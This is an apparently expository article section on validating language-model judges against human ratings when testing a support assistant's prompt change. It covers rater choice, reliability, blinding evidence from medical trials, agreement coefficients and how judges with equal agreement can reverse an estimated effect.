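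Fu and colleagues trained their network on the study's own ratings, whereas a team usually gives its judge written instructions. This makes the judge more like the autoencoder in the laboratory's follow-up, *Combining Unsupervised Learning and Statistical Inference For Multimodal N-of-1 Trials* (2023), which was trained without labels. But the leakage that affected the augmented network can still occur if the team rewrites the instructions until the judge agrees with people on the test outputs, or includes some of those rated outputs in the judge's prompt as examples. The team should therefore use separate outputs to tune the judge and to check it.

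The acne network also had no connection with the skin it scored, whereas a judge may be the same model as the assistant, or a closely related one, and may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The researchers controlled their network, but a provider can update a hosted judge during a study.

Hiding the condition is harder with text. Suppose the new prompt tells the assistant to apologise first and then list the next steps. Every new output will show which prompt produced it, even after the team has removed all the labels. A judge that favours lists or longer answers could then reward the new prompt whether or not customers got better help. Removing the lists before scoring would remove part of the change under test, and human raters would see the same clues. (A photograph could give away the treatment too, if the gel left a shine on the skin.)

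The team can test how well the judge detects the condition by having it predict which prompt produced each output. If it is right about half the time, it probably can't tell the prompts' outputs apart. A high success rate would mean that the judge could treat the prompts differently, though it might still score them fairly.

### A layout for the prompt test

For an assistant without persistent memory, the support team could organise its test as follows.

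1. Run each of the 200 tasks under both prompts, with the same starting files, customer details and hardware limits. Reset the environment before every run.
2. Repeat each combination of task and prompt five times, which gives 2,000 outputs. Microsoft recommends at least five runs of each scenario.
3. Divide the runs into five blocks of 400, each containing every task once under each prompt, and shuffle the order within each block. Run the blocks at different times and on different days, as Anthropic's engineers suggest for public coding benchmarks.
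4. Once all the outputs are in, remove the condition labels and shuffle the outputs again. Score them one at a time with a single version of the judge and fixed instructions.

The blocks follow N-of-1 trials, in which researchers often randomise the order of treatments within short blocks, as Konigorski and colleagues explain. If the provider withdraws the model after three blocks, the team still has equal numbers of runs under each prompt. The second shuffle protects against changes in the judge. If the team scored all the outputs from the old prompt first and the provider then updated the judge, the update would look like an effect of the new prompt.

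Each of the five repetitions has to be a new run of the assistant. Scoring one output five times shows how much the judge varies, but not how much the assistant varies. Konigorski and colleagues discuss a similar distinction in medicine between measuring a patient several times during one treatment period and giving the treatment several times.

Using one version of the judge throughout a test keeps its biases constant but doesn't correct them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated scores from three judge models, each with four prompts. Every combination of model and prompt gave consistent scores across five runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. Yet the three models ranked the responses differently, and these differences were the largest source of error, at 9.5% of the total variance. A team that only reran its own judge would see the high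 alpha but would not detect the differences between models.

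## Choosing and testing the human reference

When judge models rank the same responses differently, a team needs human ratings to find out which ranking is closest to people's own. But people disagree too, so the team has to decide whose judgment it wants, how many people should rate each output, how to settle disagreements, and what raters may see. Each decision can change the effect that the judge should reproduce.

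### Whose judgment

Suppose the new prompt makes the assistant promise refunds that company policy forbids. Customers might rate the replies higher and policy specialists might rate them lower, and neither group would be wrong. The finance staff, who never see the conversations but have to deal with the promises, might have a third opinion.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared how two kinds of human rater judge emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 reply three times to each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies on three constructs. Soothe covers comfort, such as calling the user's feelings understandable. Reframe covers offering another way to see the situation. Endorse covers agreeing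 with the user's account of what happened and who behaved badly. Each construct combines three behaviours. A rater marks each behaviour as present or absent and grades those present from 1 to 4.

According to the judges, both personas soothed more than the default. The friend persona also raised Endorse by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist persona lowered it by 0.10. But 94 American adults rated 90 of the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and their average ratings did not differ significantly: 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. A developer who used lay helpfulness ratings as the outcome measure would probably conclude that the choice of persona hardly matters.

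Part of the gap comes from the question, since a reply can be helpful and still take the user's side. But the lay raters also struggled when Chi and colleagues asked them about the behaviours directly. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme scored 60 of the same replies. Both marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 cases, and the lay majority noticed it in 18 of those.

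The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last row gives an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between replies.

| Who is compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' mean and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
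| Experts' mean and Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' mean and lay mean | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay mean and Qwen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay mean and Claude | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Single lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Both judges agree better with the experts than with the lay raters on every construct, so a team could rate the same judge good or mediocre depending on which group it used as the reference. The expert reference is unreliable for Endorse, where the 95% interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The experts rated all three replies to each of 20 posts, so their ratings could be used to estimate the persona effect directly. But Chi and colleagues report only the agreement coefficients in their main results, and these support the judges' scores on single replies better than they support the persona effect.

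The 94 adults who served as lay raters weren't quite users either, because they were reading replies to someone else's distress. A person who had written one of the posts might have rated the replies differently.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of reference mattered. They had 24 linguistics students and one experienced linguist label the emotions and value judgments expressed in TED talks. The language models agreed best with the experienced linguist, and the students didn't agree well with one another. The linguist's labels for 440 sentences served as the gold standard. They may have been the best reference available, but with only one expert rater, we can't know how often a second would have chosen the same labels.

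### How many raters

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects differences between the outputs, with the rest coming from the raters. Low reliability limits how well any scorer can appear to do. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the scorer's, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the human reference and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the scorer's correlation with the average rating that a very large panel of similar people would give. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Averaging over $k$ raters raises the reliability from $R_1$, the figure for a single rater, to

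$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

The lay ratings of Endorse are an extreme case. A single rater's reliability was 0.08, and each reply had about three raters, so the reliability of their mean was about 0.24/1.16 = 0.21. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a huge lay panel would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with these means, the square root of their reliability. Qwen's kappa of 0.40, though low, is close to that ceiling. The comparison is approximate because kappa isn't a correlation and the estimate of 0.08 is imprecise. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 46 lay raters per reply for Endorse, but only 10 for Soothe.

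The ceiling can fail if the scorer and the raters share a bias. If both overrate long answers, for example, their errors will correlate and inflate the observed agreement.

Averaging also explains why a judge can agree with a panel's mean better than two humans agree with each other. The mean contains less noise than any one person's ratings, so it is easier to match. For this reason, Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that their judges outperformed the experts, whose agreement on Endorse was only 0.40.

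Treating the kappas as correlations gives an estimate of how much averaging contributes. With a reliability of 0.40, one expert's ratings would correlate at $\sqrt{0.40} = 0.63$ with the mean of a very large expert panel. The mean of two experts has a reliability of 0.57, so it would correlate at 0.76 with the large panel. A judge as good as one expert would therefore reach about 0.63 × 0.76 = 0.48 against the mean of two. The real judges reached 0.63 and 0.65, so averaging explains only part of their lead. Chance could explain the rest, because if the experts' true agreement were 0.64, the top of its interval, a judge as good as one expert would reach 0.71.

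On Soothe, the same calculation predicts 0.84 for a judge as good as one expert, but the two judges reached only 0.67 and 0.72. They look worse than a single expert, although their coefficients are slightly higher than on Endorse. A simpler check is to compare both the judge and the second expert with the same first expert.

Low reliability in human ratings does less damage to an effect estimate than to a correlation. If the target is the average rating that people of a certain kind would give, and raters are assigned to outputs at random, their individual quirks make the estimated difference between two prompts less precise but don't bias it. With enough ratings, the support team could therefore get a usable estimate of the human effect, even if the ratings were so noisy that any judge would appear to match them poorly on single outputs.

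### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters differ in a consistent direction. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied this with a Rasch model, a type of model from educational testing that separates the strictness of the marker from the quality of the work. Their material was a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model is

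$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses response $k$, such as "strongly agree", over the response just below it. The odds rise with the hatefulness of the comment, $\theta_n$, and fall with the difficulty of the question, $\delta_i$, and the severity of the rater, $\alpha_j$. A question about genocide is more difficult than one about disrespect, because fewer comments call for genocide than show disrespect. A severe rater here is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. The last term, $\tau_k$, is the threshold for response $k$.

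Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the scale with the human ratings and then placed language models on it, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine models in their main analysis were less severe than the median human, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

The usual summary statistics would not have shown most of this. When only the nine models' ratings set the scale, the resulting order of comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human order. But a rank correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in severity and reveals little about individual questions, on which the models differed from people in opposite directions. They applied the overall label "hate speech" even more readily than their general leniency would predict, but were mostly more reluctant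 to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. These differences would partly cancel out in a total score.

Agreement among the models was no better a safeguard. On the question about violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, yet the thresholds were out of order, so the five responses didn't work as five increasing steps. The order of the ten questions also mattered. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by a factor of 1.84. A 50% chance of choosing the more hateful one would become about 35%.

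Severity also affects how a team should divide work among its human raters. Suppose one rater passes 80% of any batch of support replies and another passes 60%. If the lenient rater scores all the new prompt's outputs and the strict one scores all the old prompt's, the team will measure a 20-point gain that comes entirely from the raters. Each rater should score equal numbers of outputs from both prompts, preferably on the same items. The acne trials avoided the problem because all five raters scored every photograph.

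### Settling disagreements

A team with several ratings for each output can average them, take the majority, or have the raters discuss the output until they agree. Averaging and voting can give different effects, so the judge's effect has to be compared with a human effect calculated by the same rule. Suppose 45% of raters would pass each output from the old prompt and 55% would pass each output from the new one. The average rises by 10 points. With majority votes among three independent raters, the pass rate rises by about 15 points, from 43% to 57%. A very large panel voting by majority would fail every old output and pass every new one.

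Raters may disagree even when they are careful and equally strict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers outputs for which a single rater may find more than one rating reasonable, because the instructions are vague or context is missing. For example, a support reply that correctly refuses a refund but leaves the customer without a solution could pass if "resolved" means the assistant followed policy, and fail if it means the customer's problem is gone. Most studies still require the rater to choose one label.

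Forcing raters to choose one answer discards information that can't be recovered from their answers alone. Suppose 65% of raters answer "pass" and 35% answer "fail". Every rater may have found only one answer acceptable, or 50% may have accepted only "pass", 20% only "fail", and 30% both, with that last group splitting evenly. Both cases produce the same forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the full sets of acceptable ratings from forced answers only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings fit.

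An effect estimate can be distorted if people and the judge treat borderline outputs differently. If people usually pass borderline replies and the judge usually fails them, a new prompt that produces more of them will have a worse estimated effect under the judge's scores than under human ones. Suppose 10% of replies are borderline under the old prompt and 20% under the new one. If the judge fails all of these and people pass them all, the two effect estimates will differ by 10 percentage points, even if the judge and people agree on every other reply.

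Guerdan and colleagues tested how much forced choices matter when a team picks a judge. On 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the judges that ranked best by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse in later use than those chosen with full sets of acceptable ratings. The size of that gap depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second label. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated this rate using a range of values taken from the judges. The judges varied widely. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

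The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. If a team already has forced-choice ratings, it can collect both types of rating for a small subset of outputs and use them to estimate how raters choose one label when they consider several reasonable. In the simulations, a subset of 100 outputs worked almost as well as complete data.

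### What the raters may see

Human raters and the judge should see the same evidence about each output. For example, if the judge has a company's refund policy and the raters don't, some of their disagreements will come from the missing document. Neither should see which condition produced the output, and the raters shouldn't see the judge's score, which could influence their own.

Medicine has good evidence on how knowing the condition affects raters. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, usually in the same patients. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and one from the unblinded assessments, dividing the odds of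 treatment failure in the treated group by the odds in the control group. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average, which made the treatments look more effective.

The bias occurred despite fairly high agreement. In the 12 trials with the relevant data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between their estimated treatment effects. Compared with the blinded assessors, the unblinded ones recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups but 35% fewer in the treated groups. This produced the bias because, in the terms of the residual identity, their average error differed between conditions.

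Later estimates of the exaggeration are smaller. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues extended the comparison to 66 trials in 2025 and found a ratio of 0.71, an exaggeration of 29%. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three such studies, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86. For outcomes on a rating scale, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations.

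Comparisons between blinded and unblinded trials are less consistent. One pooled estimate in the same review is 1.01, or almost no exaggeration, but it mixes subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, and the trials may differ in many other ways. Comparisons within trials are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Even there, the direction varied, and in 6 of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 21 trials the unblinded assessors were not the more optimistic ones.

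Ratios of this size would make a large difference to the support team's figures. Suppose blinded raters would pass 71% of the old outputs and 76% of the new ones. If knowing which prompt produced an output changed only the ratings of the new outputs, a ratio of 0.86 would raise the measured gain from 5 points to nearly 8, and a ratio of 0.64 would raise it to 12. Raters hired for an afternoon may care less about the result than doctors testing a treatment, but the raters are often the engineers who wrote the new prompt.

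A label such as "improved prompt" in a judge's input could shift its scores, even though the judge has no stake in the result. If the human raters don't see the label, the shift will show up as disagreement between their scores and the judge's. If they see it too, their scores may shift the same way, making an effect created by the label look real.

Even without labels, the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study guessed the persona behind a reply correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mainly because they recognised the therapist persona. Once the support team's raters have finished scoring, the team can give them the same guessing test it gives its judge, then check whether the effect is larger among those who guessed well.

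## Measuring agreement on single outputs, and the thresholds in use

Once people have rated some of the support team's outputs without knowing which prompt produced them, the team can check how closely the judge's scores match the human ratings. Several coefficients measure this agreement, and researchers have set minimum values for most of them. But using two judges with the same coefficient value can still lead to opposite estimates of the effect of changing the prompt.

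### Agreement on pass-or-fail marks

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that get the same mark from the judge and the human reference. A useless judge can score high on it. For example, if people pass 95% of outputs, a judge that passes every output agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_H\,p_S + (1-p_H)(1-p_S)$$

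Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_H$ and $p_S$ are the pass rates of the humans and the judge. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is the agreement two raters with those pass rates would reach by marking outputs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything gets 0.

This correction makes kappa depend on how common passes are. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, half of them wrong passes and half wrong fails. Its kappa is 0.78 if people pass 65% of outputs, but only 0.44 if they pass 90%. A judge's kappa can therefore fall when the assistant improves, even if the judge makes mistakes just as often.

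Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled randomly among the outputs. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and, given a suitable measure of distance, with ratings on a scale. Because it treats the judge as one more rater, a low value doesn't show whether the judge disagrees with the people or the people disagree among themselves.

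Alpha can be far below percent agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled the same 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. For commercial issues in one study, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. For fiscal policy in another, they agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73. Fewer than 14% of the labels in the first study were positive, so coders who mostly answered "no" would often have agreed by chance.

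### Agreement on scales

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the usual choice is weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of outputs that people score $i$ and the judge scores $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Linear weights, $|i-j|$, make it count twice as much.

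Quadratic weights penalise small errors only lightly, even when the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose people use the scores 1 to 5 equally often, and the judge raises every score below 5 by one point. It matches people exactly on only a fifth of the outputs, but its quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80. Suppose instead that the judge does this only under the new prompt and matches people exactly under the old one, while people's scores have the same distribution under both. Kappa across all the outputs is then 0.90, yet the judge's average score is 0.8 points higher under the new prompt, while people's average is unchanged.

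Intraclass correlations come in two versions, one for consistency and one for absolute agreement. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, used both to compare language-model judges with psychiatrically trained experts:

$$ICC_C = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}$$

$$ICC_A = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

There are $n$ items and $k$ raters. $MS_R$ measures how much the items differ from one another, $MS_C$ how much the raters' averages differ, and $MS_E$ the remaining variation. If a judge scores every item exactly half a point higher than the human did, the consistency version is still 1, but the absolute-agreement version is below 1.

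The choice between consistency and absolute agreement can change the verdict on a judge. On a five-point scale for empathy, GPT-4o's scores were on average 0.82 points higher than the experts'. Its consistency was 0.84 and its absolute agreement 0.29. Badawi and colleagues use a common set of bands in which values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and anything higher excellent. By these bands, the judge was good on consistency and poor on absolute agreement. They calculated both coefficients from the average scores of nine sources of answers, with each average taken over 1,000 conversations, so the figures are weak evidence of agreement on single answers. With only nine averages, the 95% interval for consistency ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

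Consistency ignores a constant offset in the judge's scores, which is harmless when comparing prompts because the offset cancels out of the difference. But if the judge adds half a point only under the new prompt, the shift biases the comparison, and the formula treats part of it as leftover variation, along with ordinary noise. The coefficient can still be high when outputs differ a lot in quality.

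Medical researchers often report a mean difference with limits of agreement instead. The mean difference is the average residual, $\bar R$, and the limits are $\bar R \pm 1.96\,s_R$, where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If a judge scores 0.3 points too high on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, the limits are −0.68 and 1.28. About 95% of the residuals should fall between the limits if they are roughly normal. Residuals from pass-or-fail marks can't be, so the limits mean little for them. The mean difference shows the direction of the errors, which none of the coefficients does. However, the mean difference over all the outputs can be zero because errors under one prompt cancel errors under the other.

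### Two judges with the same agreement

Suppose people pass 60 of 100 outputs under condition A and 70 of 100 under condition B. Judge 1 wrongly passes five outputs and wrongly fails five in each condition. Judge 2 wrongly passes ten outputs under A and wrongly fails ten under B.

| | Passes under A | Passes under B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 70 | +10 points |
| Judge 1 | 60 + 5 − 5 = 60 | 70 + 5 − 5 = 70 | +10 points |
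| Judge 2 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 70 − 10 = 60 | −10 points |

Over all 200 outputs, each judge makes 120 correct passes, 60 correct fails, ten wrong passes and ten wrong fails. Both agree with people 90% of the time. Since both also pass 65% of outputs overall, as people do, chance agreement is $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.78$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 0.78 too, and the mean difference is zero for both judges.

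Calculating agreement separately for each condition wouldn't reveal the problem. Both judges agree with people on 90% of outputs under each condition. Judge 1's kappa is 0.79 under A and 0.76 under B, while Judge 2's is 0.78 under both, so Judge 2 looks slightly more consistent even though it reverses the effect. The judges differ only in the direction of their errors. Judge 1's mean residual is zero in each condition, while Judge 2's is +0.10 under A and −0.10 under B.

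The disagreement rate does limit how wrong the effect can be. With pass-or-fail marks, each disagreement produces a residual of +1 or −1. The mean residual in a condition therefore can't be further from zero than that condition's disagreement rate, $d_A$ or $d_B$. By the residual identity, the error in the effect is the difference between the two mean residuals, so

$$|\bar R_B - \bar R_A| \le |\bar R_B| + |\bar R_A| \le d_B + d_A = 2d$$

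The last step assumes equal numbers of outputs in the two conditions, so that the overall disagreement rate $d$ is the average of $d_A$ and $d_B$. Judge 2 reaches the limit, since it disagrees with people on 10% of outputs and its estimate of the effect is off by 20 points. For scores on a scale, the same argument works with the average absolute difference in place of the disagreement rate.

The limit is looser when the groups differ in size. With 50 outputs from one condition and 150 from the other, 20 disagreements could all fall in the smaller group and move its pass rate by 40 percentage points.

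Suppose people would find that the support team's new prompt brings a gain of five points. The judge is certain to get the direction right only if it agrees with them on more than 97.5% of outputs. Nakamura and colleagues agreed with one another that often in only one of their 14 studies.

A judge's error will usually be smaller than the worst case. If the direction of each error were random, a 10% disagreement rate on 1,000 independent outputs per prompt would typically shift the effect by about 1.4 points. The team can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether its judge's error is closer to 1.4 points or to 20.

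*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias later estimates by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. For a difference in pass rates between two equal groups, however, the bias can't exceed ten points at that accuracy, though this is still twice the gain that the support team measured. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives as a condition for unbiased estimates that a model's errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. The prompt test only needs the average error to be the same under both prompts, because it then cancels out.

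### Thresholds from classrooms and essay marking

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, sets standards for single-case experiments, which are closely related to N-of-1 trials. *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) contains the pilot version of these standards. More than one person must score at least 20% of the data points in each condition, including some from every phase of the experiment. The observers should agree at least 80% to 90% of the time on average, or reach a kappa of at least 0.60. A study that doesn't satisfy these requirements fails the standards regardless of its results.

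These minimums help a reviewer decide whether a second observer would have recorded much the same behaviour as the first. They don't rule out a change in the observers' standards between phases, which Kratochwill and colleagues list as a separate threat. The sampling rule is more useful to the support team than the minimums because it would require human ratings of 200 outputs from each prompt, which the team could also use to estimate the mean residual under each prompt.

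*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposes several checks for deciding whether a machine can help mark students' essays, where each student's score matters. The quadratic-weighted kappa and the correlation between machine and human scores should both be at least 0.70. Agreement between the machine and a human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

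Judge 2 would meet the minimums for kappa and correlation, as well as the limit on the average difference over all 200 outputs. It would fail if the team applied that limit to each condition separately, because its ten-point errors are about 0.2 standard deviations. But a judge that met the limit in each condition could still be 0.15 standard deviations too generous under one prompt and 0.15 too harsh under the other. At these pass rates, the measured effect would be wrong by about 14 points.

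The worst-case bound shows how much error the minimum thresholds allow. The kappa rows assume that people and the judge each pass 65% of all outputs.

| Minimum | Disagreement rate | Largest possible error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% agreement | 20% | 40 points |
| 90% agreement | 10% | 20 points |
| Kappa of 0.60 | 18% | 36 points |
| Kappa of 0.70 | 14% | 27 points |

### Tests for replacing a human rater

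Noise in the human ratings lowers a judge's apparent agreement with them, and a fixed minimum does not adjust for this. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore compare the judge with individual raters in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
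2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the rater's share minus a margin.
3. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The margin allows for a judge costing less than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. In their experiments with models from the GPT-4o generation, nine of ten datasets had at least one model that passed with some form of prompting. They warn that a researcher could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak raters, so they ask researchers to report how well the raters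 agree with one another alongside the result.

The test pools the items from all conditions, so it can't distinguish the two example judges. Suppose three raters each disagree with the reference mark on a random tenth of the 200 outputs, independently of one another. Both judges are then exactly as accurate as each rater, and both would very probably pass even with a margin of 0.1.

Requiring the same raters to score every item is a practical obstacle, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this many times with resampled items. By default, the swap may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, for example, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha for the mixed panel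 has to stay above 0.56 after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of the 201 pairings of model and dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% passed with each model's best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though human agreement there was very high (alpha of 0.90). One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check the test's decisions against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

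The allowance grows as human agreement falls, which can make the test too easy to pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among the humans was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests check whether a judge could replace a person on a panel of raters. A team could reasonably use them to choose a judge for labelling data. But passing them does not justify trusting the judge's effect estimate, because a judge with the same overall accuracy as the person it replaces may make its mistakes on different outputs.

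### What drug regulators accepted

Regulators have allowed a learned scorer to help determine the results of drug trials. In February 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method, a tool called AIM-NASH. The American regulator, the FDA (2025), followed in December. The tool scores liver biopsies from people with MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. Trials can use the scores to select patients and to decide whether a drug worked.

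EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI tested its tool, AIM-NASH. Two specialists scored each biopsy, and a third settled their disagreements to produce the reference scores. Other pathologists scored the biopsies individually. PathAI then calculated a linearly weighted kappa against the reference for both the individual pathologists and AIM-NASH, and compared the two using margins it had set in advance. AIM-NASH was no worse than the pathologists on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and swollen cells, the features on which pathologists disagree most. The FDA similarly summarises its evidence as showing that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

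This evidence concerns single biopsies and on its own would not resolve the two-judge problem. But EMA also considered published re-analyses of several completed trials, in which researchers rescored the biopsies with AIM-NASH. It concluded that rescoring made the trials' results clearer without adding bias. These re-analyses are more relevant than the kappas to anyone who wants to use a scorer to measure effects.

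The permission is also narrow. A pathologist has to examine each slide, accept or reject every score, and take responsibility for the final reading. The European opinion covers only the current, locked version of the tool, with slides from one model of scanner, and a major change may require a new application. The support team wants its judge to mark 2,000 outputs without anyone reviewing them, so the two cases would differ even if the judge matched AIM-NASH's kappas.

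### From agreement to conclusions

Recent models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In a comparison across 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the texts and instructions that they had used themselves. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The 165 crowd workers who labelled a smaller selection of the texts agreed with the coders less well than the models did.

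The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided the coders. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and vague instructions cause much of the disagreement. When they rewrote the instructions for one study, alpha among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. However, the human benchmark was fairly easy to match because the coders had no training or practice round. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

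Their main results concern labels, so they don't show whether the models would have reproduced the 14 studies' findings. Nakamura and colleagues do propose carrying the ambiguity into later estimates by counting every ambiguous text first as 0 and then as 1, and reporting the range. For a difference between two prompts, the width of the range is the sum of the two shares of ambiguous outputs. If 5% of the support team's outputs were ambiguous under each prompt, the range would be ten percentage points wide, twice the measured gain.

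Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested whether conclusions change when model labels replace human ones. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they fitted one regression to the human labels and another to a model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion.

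Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about 50% of the time. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Labels chosen at random would have led to a wrong conclusion 53% of the time. Depending on the model, 4% to 16% of the differences that were significant in the human labels came out significant in the opposite direction. When a model found a significant difference in the right direction, its estimate of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

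Baumann and colleagues measured performance on single texts with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Higher scores generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human labellers didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. On several tasks, some models led to more wrong conclusions than simulated labels with the same F1 score and random errors, which suggests that the models' mistakes were related to the groups being compared.

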